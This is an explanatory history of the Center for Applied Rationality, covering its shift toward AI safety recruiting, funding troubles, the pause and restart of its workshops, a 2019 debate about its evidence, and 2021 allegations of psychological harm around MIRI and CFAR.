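# CFAR after 2019: the end of its regular workshops and the debate over its AI risk strategy

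## What was CFAR, and why did its workshops stop?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning techniques to adults at residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to a wiki entry on the EA Forum (2022). Many of CFAR's donors and participants came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. From 2016, CFAR worked mainly to reduce the risk from advanced AI. It cancelled its workshops in March 2020, ran four more in the autumn of 2022, and started again in November 2025.

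CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley nonprofit, which works on AI risk. By its own account, MIRI spent about 2006 to 2012 mainly trying to build communities of people who cared about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and about solving problems well in general. One of these was the rationality community, which gathers on LessWrong, a web forum where readers vote posts and comments up or down. The community's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon recalled that she took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion. CFAR's classic classes derive from the essays.

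CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasted about four and a half days and cost $3,900. About 25 participants shared a house with the instructors, practised techniques in pairs, and talked into the evening about their careers and habits. They learned, for instance, to make trigger-action plans (deciding in advance what to do when a certain cue occurs) and to look for a double crux (an underlying disagreement that, if settled, would settle the larger one for both sides). Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer. Total attendance was roughly 1,900, counting repeat visitors each time they came.

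### The turn to AI risk

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, posted to LessWrong on 3 December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR would focus on people working on existential risk, particularly AI safety. She argued that poor collective epistemology, or how a group forms its beliefs, hindered AI safety efforts more than a shortage of supporters did, and that people who endorse AI safety as a slogan, without understanding the reasoning behind it, add little. CFAR would therefore try to improve both individual thinking and the social habits that let people think together, within the fairly small groups tackling existential risk. Its intended audiences were graduate students and researchers in AI, EA students choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to understand how thinking works.

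One reader responded that they had been willing to attend a workshop that May partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose AI work they doubted. Another feared that participants would feel pressured to accept that AI safety was important instead of thinking it through. CFAR told a third reader that the general workshops would continue, partly because it valued an independent rationality community and partly because it still needed the fees.

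The most concrete result of the new focus was a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which CFAR and MIRI first held in February 2018. The workshops recruited and trained programmers for alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Roughly half the teaching was CFAR's rationality material, and the other half covered the alignment problem. Timelines Wiki lists seven more AIRCS workshops in 2018. By late 2019, MIRI typically drew its hires from AIRCS and expected to run ten workshops in 2020, up from eight (MIRI 2019).

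### The organisation at the end of 2019

In a progress report that December, CFAR (2019) said its number of workshop-days had stayed roughly constant for three years, even though its staff was considerably smaller than in 2017 and 2018. A third of staff time went to AIRCS. AIRCS and a MIRI summer programme together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over the past two years. CFAR thought its morale and internal culture had improved. It was hiring, and it planned a 2020 much like 2018 and 2019.

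The same report said that staff worked nearly all their waking hours during workshops, which took up about a third of their working days. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left, five said that burnout was a substantial part of the reason. To address this, CFAR was considering working in three sprints of three months each in 2020, with the whole staff taking a one-month sabbatical between sprints to learn, rest and pursue their own projects. A former employee who had left "fairly burnt" in October 2018 commented that the problem had little to do with a shortage of operations staff, which suggests that hiring alone would not have solved it.

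In late 2019 CFAR had enough money for the near term, but its funding after that was uncertain. In a financial overview, CFAR (2019) put its 2018 revenue at about $2.2 million. Half came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on existential risk, and $800,000 of BERI's money paid the deposit on a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, California. Revenue for 2019 had reached about $1.5 million by 1 December, with 84% from grants and 16% from workshops. CFAR then had about $1.4 million, enough for 12 months at its expected costs of $115,000 a month, though it preferred to hold enough for 18. Only $650,000 of this was cash, which would last less than six months. The rest was grants still to arrive and reimbursements due from MIRI.

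The largest worry was the loss of funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes. It had given CFAR about $500,000 a year since 2016, over a third of what CFAR now expected to spend annually, but had decided to end its general support. Open Philanthropy recommended a last "exit grant" of $375,000, which it described as approximately one year of operating support, though at CFAR's own rate of spending it would last little more than three months. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support when it announced the grant. The grant was awarded in February 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020), and CFAR was by then looking for new funders to avoid major cutbacks.

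In CFAR's 2025 fundraising post, Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they believed CFAR would help in some other way. EA participants also accounted for a good share of the fees, and the price bothered them less because they thought of it as an EA expense. So CFAR's income depended heavily on people believing it was useful for AI safety, and above all on MIRI wanting to hire.

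### From the stop to the restart

CFAR began 2020 normally, with one mainline workshop and one AIRCS workshop. According to its December newsletter, at the start of March it cancelled all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, including one due to begin within a week, to give people time to prepare for the coronavirus. The March workshop was to have been a sort of final exam for a class of trainee instructors, and CFAR ended their training programme without it.

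With the offices closed, CFAR declared a "workshop sabbatical" for learning and outside projects, which it had wanted to do for a while. In response to the EA Forum question *How is it going with CFAR?*, someone replying on CFAR's behalf said it had already planned to set aside a couple of months that year for a sabbatical. The options for afterwards included online workshops and mentoring by video.

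The sabbatical ended around September. CFAR then took on small projects: coaching for alumni at $40 an hour, a "naturalism" school that taught rationality more like botany than like a coding bootcamp, an online workshop for staff at the note-taking company Roam, and an inquiry into how organisations become rigid. CFAR ran no fundraiser that winter.

In the same month, MIRI gave up on much of the work for which CFAR had been finding people. Its executive director, Nate Soares, reported in the strategy update from MIRI (2020) that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling them back to look for new approaches.

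CFAR then became so quiet that in 2022 a LessWrong user called niplav publicly asked whether it was defunct. The post drew 34 comments, according to Longterm Wiki, a catalogue of writing on AI safety. Salamon replied that CFAR still had a handful of core staff, all part-time and paid hourly, and was running small experimental workshops. She said an internal committee funded only projects that someone at CFAR felt personally driven to carry out, and the mainline workshops had lapsed because nobody felt that way about them. Salamon herself did not quite have the drive or the stomach to run them. She added that MIRI was mostly not recruiting, or not in the old way, so helping it recruit no longer gave CFAR a purpose.

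Other people did have the drive, and that July CFAR announced four free mainline workshops, to be held between late September and late November in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. They would end what CFAR called a nearly three-year hiatus during COVID. One of the two leaders, a curriculum developer, described the series as a project by several such developers and a couple of CFAR's core staff, and declined to speak for CFAR itself. A commenter urged readers to stay away because CFAR had failed to safeguard participants in the past. The developer replied that the team knew of those mistakes and believed it could do better. All four workshops took place. CFAR had also raised the possibility of workshops in California in spring 2023, but no mainline workshop followed until the one that its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) describes as the first since 2022.

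CFAR began its restart with a mini-workshop at Arbor Summer Camp that used about half old material and half new. In September 2025 it announced the end of "about five years of hibernation" and offered two pilot workshops, one in California from 5 to 9 November and one near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. Prices ranged from $2,000, for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year, to $5,000 for most people earning over $170,000. The old fee of $3,900, set in 2012, equals about $5,500 in 2025 dollars, so even the standard top price was lower in real terms. CFAR hoped to roughly break even at these prices.

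The November workshop lost about $28,400. In its December fundraising post, CFAR reported having about $129,000, enough for four months, and said it needed about $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through 2026. It planned about four mainline workshops for the year and expected to lose about $130,600 on them, assuming costs and revenues like November's plus the extra expense of a venue in Austin. Salamon wrote that if the new approach could not pay for itself, she would rather close CFAR than return to the old one.

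The January workshop went ahead. On 16 June 2026, Kingsley and pregreene announced the next one in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. It was scheduled for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. Before that workshop, Salamon wrote on CFAR's behalf in an update on the crowdfunding site Manifund that the fundraiser had fallen short of its goal, though the donations had helped pay for the workshops. She listed one workshop in January and the next in September, about half the pace CFAR had planned.

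### What kept the workshops from coming back

"Five years of hibernation" is a loose description, because the Czech workshops took place during that period. The mainline workshops stopped twice, for about two and a half years from March 2020 and for three years from November 2022. The regular programme backed by Salamon was dormant throughout. The two gaps may have had different causes.

The pandemic explains when the workshops first stopped. CFAR had a full year planned and a workshop a week away when it cancelled. Restrictions and caution would also have kept a residential course closed long afterwards. But they can't explain the second gap, which began just after CFAR had held four residential events in one autumn.

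Burnout made the pause welcome. CFAR was already discussing sabbaticals in December 2019, before the pandemic, but it had in mind breaks of a month at a time, and the sabbatical it took lasted about half a year. Exhaustion better explains why nobody hurried to rebuild the old operation than why it paused. Salamon later recalled weeks of more than 60 hours and compared the instructors' troubles to those of a travelling band. When she restarted the workshops, she made every instructor very part-time.

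The evidence on money is mixed. CFAR had said openly that Open Philanthropy's exit might force cutbacks. Yet an organisation in serious need of cash would have been unlikely to skip its winter fundraiser in 2020 or run four free workshops in 2022. Funding may have mattered more in the second gap. Salamon noted in 2025 that the funding environment had been different when CFAR planned the free workshops, and that offering free mainlines now seemed imprudent. MIRI's retreat probably did more damage than any single lost grant, because it removed many donors' reason for giving.

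Salamon has given the most direct account of why the pause lasted so long. In 2020 she changed her mind about how CFAR had been trying to bring large numbers of people into agreement. Replying to comments on CFAR's 2025 announcement, she wrote that the difficulty of protecting people's judgement inside groups was "more or less why this CFAR reboot took me five years". Somebody relaunching a project has an incentive to describe the gap as a period of reflection, so her explanation calls for some caution. But she had already written of lacking the stomach for mainlines in 2022, when she had no relaunch to promote. She also cited the end of MIRI's recruiting in that same exchange, and it is hard to say how much each reason mattered, because both date from 2020.

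The Czech workshops went ahead because other people wanted to lead them when Salamon did not want to run mainlines herself. CFAR evidently still had the money and the instructors to hold workshops in 2022. For most of the five years, it seems to have lacked anyone with both the wish and the standing to make them regular again.

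## What did CFAR's staff claim and concede in December 2019?

On 19 December 2019, less than three months before its workshops stopped, CFAR posted an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) thread on LessWrong, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), to accompany its year-end fundraiser. Staff took questions for 24 hours from the morning of 20 December, and some planned to keep replying until about 2 January. They answered as individuals because they thought individual speech was often more interesting than institutional speech, and they disagreed with one another on some questions.

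### Ben Pace's question

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, started the longest argument. He thought the Sequences had given the site's readers a shared way of reasoning, and that without one, groups of more than 10 or 20 people can't talk well about anything that isn't highly empirical. But he guessed that at least a quarter of the people at recent CFAR events had not read the Sequences and felt no need to turn their ideas into explicit models that others could build on. He increasingly felt the same about the staff.

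Pace granted that people learned valuable things about themselves at CFAR, but he expected that in five years many of them would have added nothing to the community's common knowledge, even for readers willing to consider odd kinds of evidence. His example was co-founder Valentine Smith, who had since left. Smith had written on LessWrong that he had experienced enlightenment, and had seemed confused when another user, Oliver Habryka, asked for evidence that a third party could verify. A commenter replied that Smith had misunderstood Habryka's point. Pace compared CFAR to a private company such as Apple, which learns a great deal about its business but never shares most of it, whereas scientists race to publish.

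Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, replied that some staff had objected to this side of Smith's work and had argued about it for quite a while.

Salamon called Pace's question her favourite of the session and conceded much of it. Since its first paid workshops in 2013, she said, CFAR had admitted people who didn't know the Sequences, partly to reach people the essays didn't work for. She agreed that CFAR should do more to make participants want to lay out their reasoning in pieces that others can check. She thought this was hard to teach because people come to a workshop for their own benefit, while the benefits of checkable reasoning go mostly to the group and come later. She also thought checkable reasoning mattered less in a young field like AI safety, where people often have to follow hunches they can't yet put into words. According to another reply,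 five staff members had read the Sequences and been deeply shaped by them, two had read about a third, and two had read little. CFAR had planned its sabbatical months partly so that staff could catch up on the reading.

Salamon's main defence was that one of CFAR's aims was to educate people who would later produce written knowledge, and that producing it directly was not its chief aim. She said a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for this education. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, said, for example, that he probably would not have started his series of posts on the mind as a collection of agents without CFAR's mentorship training and his conversations with and about Smith. This counts a little against Pace's prediction, since the influence came through Smith, the person Pace was worried about.

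### Circling and the carpenter's cabinet

Adam Scholl, who had written the progress report CFAR published that month, defended CFAR more briefly by saying that it helps create scientists more than it does science. He argued that improving a culture requires looking into its blind spots, and that this work often won't resemble what the culture normally does. At AIRCS workshops he kept meeting people who wondered whether a statement like "x is good" could mean anything at all. He would point to a nearby tree and describe it as a member of a biological category, then as a mid-sized object, then as an arrangement of particles. The word "tree" is still useful as long as you keep track of which description you mean. The same is true of "good", which can mean, for example, good by society's standards or by your own present preferences. Scholl was using an idea from philosophy to clear up a particular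 confusion, not trying to turn engineers into philosophers.

Scholl gave the same kind of explanation for CFAR's interest in circling, which had alarmed many rationalists. Circling is a group conversation practice in which people describe what they feel and notice about one another in the moment. He said CFAR had noticed that many promising people around it were bad at sensing what the person in front of them was feeling. He thought this mattered for research because early intuitions, such as which line of inquiry is exciting, are often hard to put into words, and a collaborator has to pick them up some other way. So CFAR went to people who practised that skill.

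Scholl then conceded that not everyone on the staff had shared this reasoning. For a while CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to him to care about circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that struck him as epistemically unhealthy. He agreed that outsiders had been right to find this worrying. By 2019 CFAR circled much less than a couple of years earlier, partly because Pete Michaud, a former executive director with a background in circling, had left, and partly because many of the staff felt they were getting less out of it.

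Said Achmiz, a designer and a persistent critic in the thread, asked whether anyone had checked that experienced circlers are good at reading other people. Eli Tyre, who worked with CFAR and had helped lead its instructor training, replied that he judges a practice by its feedback. He said that when one person in a circle guesses that another feels defensive, the other can correct the guess at once, so someone who did this for thousands of hours might plausibly improve. Achmiz doubted that the feedback was reliable or that the skill would carry over to other settings. He said Tyre had given reasons to expect circling to work but had not found out whether it does.

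Tyre mostly accepted this. His evidence was that people around him rated circling highly, some circlers seemed unusually attentive, and he had had a few meaningful realisations himself. He called this much weaker than a large result that outsiders could verify. He had also spent about 1,000 hours at circling retreats, for personal reasons, and thought he had done himself psychological damage that took six months to repair. Another commenter suggested testing whether two opponents could state each other's views better after circling together than after an ordinary discussion. Nobody in the thread reported trying this. Scholl's reason for looking into circling is sensible enough, but the claim that it repaired the blind spot rested on the impressions of people who practised it.

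The same dispute arose over lamps when Achmiz asked how Scholl had arrived at his specific advice for workshop rooms, which was to use bulbs with accurate colour rendering and yellowish shades. Tyre answered that most of what CFAR knew was "trade knowledge", the kind a carpenter has. Staff had worked with a great many people, kept what seemed to help, and could teach it far more easily in person than in writing. They taught internal double crux, an exercise in which a person holds a dialogue between two conflicting parts of their mind, because it had seemed to work on many people, though they had run no rigorous trials of it. Tyre acknowledged that knowledge built this way depends on where you start, so CFAR could have settled on a decent set of methods and missed a better one. Achmiz replied that anyone can inspect a carpenter's cabinet, but that CFAR had considerable difficulty producing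 an equivalent.

Salamon offered a way to keep both explicit and tacit knowledge, using a distinction AIRCS had taught for about a year. Explicit knowledge consists of claims that people can state and check piece by piece, such as "Amy can ride a bicycle." Tacit knowledge is skill that shows in what a person can do, such as Amy's ability to balance, which she can't teach Bob by talking. Salamon thought people err either by dismissing gut feelings as worthless, which stops early research, or by treating them as established knowledge, which ruins everyone's shared picture of the world. She hoped to write up the distinction for LessWrong.

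Pace found these answers helpful but insufficient. He didn't mind strange practices, or years of work that CFAR couldn't justify to outsiders. But he thought MIRI alternated between working privately and explaining its work, and he wanted to know whether CFAR would ever explain its own. He guessed that a group should go no longer than about five years without doing so, and added that having to make your work checkable is one of the main ways you find out whether you have learned anything real. Still, he credited CFAR with "surprisingly massive positive effects" on people trying to reduce existential risk, and wanted donors to fund it.

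Pace was right on the central point. Scholl's distinction explains why CFAR's staff published so little science, but CFAR still needed evidence, because a school for scientists also has to know whether its teaching works.

### A bridge between common sense and the singularity

In the progress report, CFAR admitted that it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals and strategy, to funders and even among its own staff. Scholl regularly met people who had dealt with CFAR extensively and still seriously misunderstood its purpose. He mainly blamed poor communication, but also the name, which led people to think CFAR wanted to make the whole population more rational. It aimed instead to spread a particular set of reasoning habits among a particular set of people.

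When a reader asked CFAR to explain itself again, Salamon said the best label she had was "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". A singularity scenario is a future in which AI far surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world. She said that taking such a future seriously was typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion. She had repeatedly seen people wonder whether they were still allowed to spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary morality still applied when so much was at stake. Some could no longer enjoy an afternoon at the beach with friends, because the conversation had nothing to do with what mattered. Others reasoned that since they already accepted one idea their neighbours found crazy, they might as well accept random mystical ones too. Salamon thought these were fixable errors that people often got over, and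 she wanted CFAR to collect what had helped people in the past and pass it on.

This also answered effective altruists who often asked Salamon why CFAR didn't run only AI safety workshops. Mainlines, alumni reunions and similar events had taken about 30% of staff workshop-days over the previous two years. She said that without them CFAR would be like a table with too few legs. She called spreading unusual mental techniques "tricky and scary", and wanted to try them on thoughtful people from many backgrounds who would report when one did harm. She described AIRCS, too, as more than recruitment, since many participants came several times, with months of ordinary life in between to digest the ideas.

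The label was a joke, but CFAR's goals for 2020 did include clarifying its mission and, if necessary, changing its name. Salamon had described these confusions vividly but explained only vaguely how CFAR helped people out of them. Readers asked how exactly it did so, how far the staff agreed on this purpose, and how long they had held it. Nobody answered these questions in the thread.

### Did the techniques help CFAR itself?

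One reader asked whether CFAR used its own techniques, whether it outperformed comparable organisations as a result, and if so why it wasn't rich. Luke Raskopf, on staff since January 2018, gave small examples. When a meeting agreed on something and moved on, he now asked who would do it and when they would check. He had also logged every visit to his swimming pool for two months without trying to change anything, and the average visit had shortened by about 15 minutes. A contractor who did research for CFAR reported using the techniques many times a day, almost never deliberately, and thought CFAR would not function at all without them. On whether CFAR was succeeding, the contractor guessed "not much, not yet", and called it disorganised much of the time. Scholl strongly suspected that the techniques improved CFAR's performance but wasn't sure what evidence he could show anyone.

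Sabien remembered the staff using CFAR's techniques informally and rarely sitting down with pen and paper to do an exercise properly. Tyre was harsher, writing that individual staff members had good habits but that CFAR as an institution made little use of rationality. He wrote his reply during the session but held it back because it seemed too easy to criticise when he wasn't going to fix the problem himself, and he posted it in 2023 with a few notes added. In 2017 the staff had spent some 20 hours of meeting time circling, besides a retreat of about 50 hours that most of them attended. Yet as far as he knew, they had never done goal factoring as a group, though CFAR taught it to participants. Goal factoring means listing the aims an activity serves and looking for better ways to meet each. He knew of no system for tracking predictions and no strategic decision that had involved a numerical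 estimate. He also thought that for several years most of the staff had not really understood why CFAR ran mainline workshops.

Tyre put about 10% of the gap down to the techniques working less well than CFAR believed, especially in groups, and 30% to the difficulty of building such an organisation. He put the other 60% down to CFAR not really trying, though he allowed that it might have had better things to do. His account is one insider's, and Salamon told him in 2019 that she had taken part in many long reviews of past hiring. But he listed specific practices that colleagues could have contradicted, which makes his criticism easier to check than the praise.

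Readers also asked why so many early employees had left. The median employee had stayed 2.2 years, and seven people, or 32%, had left within their first year. Salamon said that she had not been easy to work with. She also said that spending too much of the year at workshops is bad for people, because they need ordinary life to find out whether a change to their thinking works. She admitted that the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a course of two to three weeks that CFAR ran with MIRI, had produced "most of our least stable people" as well as research staff. CFAR planned to try replacing it with repeated shorter workshops.

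### The career figures

The closest CFAR came to showing a concrete product was its figures on careers. In the progress report, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations: MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended "a workshop of some sort", and workshops seemed to have had a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers (23%). Twelve AIRCS graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought AIRCS had played such a role in nine of those cases (75%). MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates.

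The 58% figure shows that CFAR was well connected to the field, but not that its workshops brought people into it. CFAR offered no comparison group, such as applicants who were accepted but couldn't come, so nobody can tell how many of the 38 would have become alignment researchers anyway. Some may have attended after they were hired, since CFAR had run a workshop at FHI.

The 23% and the 75% are closer to what a donor would want to know, but they depend on CFAR's own judgement of what counts as non-trivial. Four months earlier, CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reported that eight AIRCS alumni had taken new full-time safety jobs, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. The share rose to three quarters when CFAR included internships and lowered the bar from "substantial" to "non-trivial". By December, three of the 12 had left their positions and were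 no longer working as alignment researchers, though two of those positions were internships, which end anyway.

CFAR also did not report how many people had attended the AIRCS workshops, so its figures can't be converted into a success rate per participant. MIRI and CFAR had held roughly 16 of these workshops by then, so the figures amount to less than one job or internship per workshop. That may understate the workshops' eventual effect, since CFAR noted that earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to show their effects. Even this rate may be a good return if each researcher is valuable enough.

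The way CFAR's participants were selected makes these results harder to interpret. CFAR relied on word of mouth to find participants, and Scholl said in CFAR's question session that the resulting selection had been necessary for nearly all of its impact. In an earlier impact report, CFAR (2017) had found that 32% of participants already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community showed an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the others. Workshops may do more for people who arrive prepared, or they may have been credited with some gains those people would have made anyway.

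MIRI might also have filled the same posts without AIRCS. MIRI (2019) reported that donors had helped it double its research team in two years, so it had money to hire and was looking for people. If it would have found other candidates, AIRCS improved MIRI's choice of candidates more than it increased the number of researchers in the field. CFAR did claim that AIRCS let MIRI get to know candidates better, which is a benefit, but a smaller one than an extra researcher.

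CFAR itself conceded much of this. Scholl wrote that CFAR had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops, and that neither CFAR nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened without them. A set of case studies, CFAR (2017), had also relied on guesses about what alumni would have done otherwise when assessing their careers. Scholl guessed that around half of CFAR's impact came from things other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk, but there were no figures for that half.

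He also wrote that CFAR's work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, so anyone who thought that research had low value should lower their estimate of CFAR's value too. This became more relevant a year later, when MIRI scaled back much of that research. The people CFAR helped MIRI hire may still have done useful work afterwards, but a count of hires in 2019 can't show whether they did.

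CFAR promised better evidence. It wanted to hire someone to help Dan Keys, who ran its data work, and to set up an outside board that would publish reviews of its progress. It also said it would soon publish details of the career estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data". In *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, published on 30 December, executive director Telleen-Lawton (2019) told readers to expect posts from Keys about metrics. Neither the document nor the posts seem to be public. An undated archived copy of CFAR's front page, *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future*, shows the financial overview and the newsletter from that December but no impact data, though the copy may have been made too early to include it.

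In CFAR's thread, readers had asked for some of the missing facts. Nobody answered their questions about what share of CFAR's benefit came through recruiting for MIRI, whether AIRCS put anyone off working on AI risk, or what the follow-up surveys of participants showed overall.

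## Were people harmed at MIRI and CFAR? Jessica Taylor's 2021 post and the replies

CFAR's critics in 2019 mostly questioned whether its work did any good, but in October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, asked whether MIRI, CFAR and the people around them had done harm. Earlier that month, Zoe Curzi had published an account of the lasting distress she suffered at Leverage Research, an Oakland group that studied psychology in the hope of making people far more capable, and whose core project broke up in 2019. Another writer then remarked that established rationalist communities had excellent norms for preventing this kind of thing. Taylor thought this was plainly false. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), posted to LessWrong, she argued that most of what alarmed people about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

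Taylor wrote that she had a psychotic break in the autumn of 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She thought these beliefs grew out of fears that people at and around MIRI had encouraged. Still, she didn't regret working there, and she had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her.

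### Secrecy at MIRI

Taylor's claims about MIRI rest mainly on what she saw and heard as an employee. She wrote that around 2017 its leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and that MIRI then became very secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their work, because anyone on a secret project would have had to admit it. Instead, they were to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. Taylor also wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her. They argued that discussing the subject openly among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous.

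Taylor connected all this to her illness more fully that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). (An infohazard is information that is dangerous to spread.) Her job included thinking about unlikely futures in which an AI tortures vast numbers of people, and the secrecy made it hard to talk them over. She argued that when she later imagined she was creating hell, she was extending a line of thought from work. She also recalled that her boss, Nate Soares, told her the pieces needed for human-level AI were probably already out there and encouraged her to work out for herself how they fitted together. She found the task ridiculous and concluded that MIRI wanted her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge.

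In reply to the October post, Soares said he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. Taylor had written that he often described a plan to save the world by having an AI design nanotechnology for creating an emulation of a human mind. Soares said this was only his best concrete idea at the time and that he wasn't very confident in it. He also said that by "we" he had meant humanity, though Taylor may have thought he meant MIRI. He later told her that he hadn't thought it likely that the tools for human-level AI already existed, or that either of them would produce a workable design. Taylor added his corrections to her posts but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable.

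Taylor and Soares disagreed mostly about what Soares had meant. His reply did not address the secrecy rules, though he had said he wouldn't go through everything. If Taylor misread him, the rules may have made the mistake harder to correct, since she couldn't easily discuss it with colleagues. It is much less clear how much the job contributed to her illness. By her account, the break came three or four months after she left, after a psychedelic trip and three nights without sleep.

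### Pressure inside CFAR

Taylor knew CFAR less well, through friends and its events. Her main complaint was about "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix whatever in their thinking is holding them back. She wrote that Salamon did a lot of it, and that people mostly debugged those they had power over. She had also heard that CFAR's staff mixed debugging with arguments over internal conflicts, which could end with somebody leaving. One instructor had told her that the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. Salamon answered that some people did have that plan, but CFAR usually accepted people who didn't change. Taylor added this answer to her post.

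A pseudonymous commenter, apparently a former employee, went much further, writing that CFAR's leaders commonly took psychedelics and that junior staff copied them. The commenter said junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by Salamon, and that compulsory circling exposed them emotionally to leaders who perhaps didn't have their interests at heart. The commenter also wrote that Salamon pressed the team to act as if AI would arrive soon, and that at least four people who had worked with CFAR or MIRI in some capacity had psychotic episodes.

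Eli Tyre, who worked for CFAR from 2016 to 2020, replied that this did not reflect his experience at all and that several of the claims were flatly false. He said CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, so it was misleading to speak of a rank and file. He said he could easily turn down a debugging session, and that he had a deep conversation of that kind with Salamon about once every four months. The one time he remembered her discussing psychedelics, she had warned strongly against being reckless with them. As far as he knew, no employee had had a psychotic episode during or after their time at CFAR. But he acknowledged that many of the claims had a grain of truth, that he had deferred to Salamon too readily in his early years, and that some colleagues' sessions with her seemed more fraught than his own.

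Duncan Sabien, who had run the mainline workshops for about two years, agreed with more of the list. He had seen no culture of psychedelic use, and his ties with family and outside friends had grown stronger while he worked there. But he confirmed that staff had to circle. He had boycotted the sessions for several months, until CFAR told him they were part of his job. It also seemed true to him that junior staff found it hard to keep their minds private, and credible that they couldn't always tell whether a CFAR party was social or work. He noted that his own position had been fairly secure.

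The denials and the accusations conflict less than they seem to, because Tyre was speaking only of CFAR's employees, while the commenter's four people could include volunteers and MIRI staff. The fact that a colleague saw nothing also doesn't prove much. CFAR has admitted mistakes in how it dealt with Brent Dill, a member of its wider community, but Sabien wrote that Dill never grossly misbehaved in front of him, and that people who had witnessed misconduct didn't mention it because they assumed Sabien knew.

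Salamon welcomed Taylor's post and admitted that she had been manipulative in deciding what to tell CFAR's staff. Her admission makes the anonymous claims about pressure somewhat easier to believe, though she described a general pattern, not specific incidents.

Several people objected to Taylor's treating MIRI and CFAR together. Sabien, who had worked at both, called their internal cultures extremely different. Yet when a commenter guessed that CFAR was now about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else, Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, but no longer was because MIRI had dropped the research it was hiring for. A reader asked how both things could be right, and a former staff member replied that most of CFAR's effort between 2015 and 2018 had gone to other work, but that AIRCS had then become one of its two or three main activities.

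The 60% was a guess that Salamon accepted. It is close to the share CFAR had reported, which was that AIRCS and the MIRI summer programme made up half of its workshop output. The two offices may well have felt very different to the people working in them, but the difference would have mattered less to a participant who hoped that CFAR would lead to a job at MIRI.

### The psychoses and Michael Vassar

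Taylor's most serious claims were about the surrounding community. She wrote that at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR had ended up in psychiatric institutions, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time and at least one who had done shorter-term work with it. She also linked the suicides of two long-time LessWrong posters to a group formed around a blogger known as Ziz, which had split off from CFAR's circle because it thought the circle was corrupt. In November 2019, Ziz and some associates went to a CFAR retreat in masks to hand out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR, and police arrested them after the camp's administrators called for help. Taylor, who had only heard about the protest, wrote that it made her worry about how people would respond to whistleblowers.

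She acknowledged that many of the people affected had never been employees, which made it hard to hold either organisation responsible. But she thought the community had made matters worse. Leverage's members talked fairly openly about whether people could subtly influence one another's minds. Around MIRI and CFAR, she wrote, people called others crazy for considering it, so those who worried about it most worried alone.

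Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a widely read blogger in the community, offered a different explanation. He wrote that Taylor had been part of a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who now regarded it, CFAR and most of society as corrupt. Alexander alleged that this circle made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and persuaded them to take lots of drugs, and that the combination caused psychosis. He said that most, and maybe all, of the people in Taylor's cluster had been involved with Vassar's circle or with Ziz's. He also thought MIRI had been right to worry about Taylor's state of mind and to steer her toward ordinary medical treatment, as he guessed it had. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

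Readers strongly preferred Alexander's version. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reported that her first post's score was above +200 before he commented and had since fallen to +61, while his comment had reached +382. These scores reflect what readers approved of at the time, not how many people changed their minds, since a single vote on LessWrong can count for more than one point. Yudkowsky was among those who said that leaving out Vassar's role was a large oversight, to the point of being misleading.

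Alexander soon amended his comment after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with his assessment. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, which included some people Vassar had influenced, though Vassar himself might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, which Vassar denied. According to another LessWrong user, Alexander later decided that the link between Vassar and the psychoses was mostly correlation and apologised to both Vassar and Taylor. If so, he largely gave up the explanation that had done most to discredit her post.

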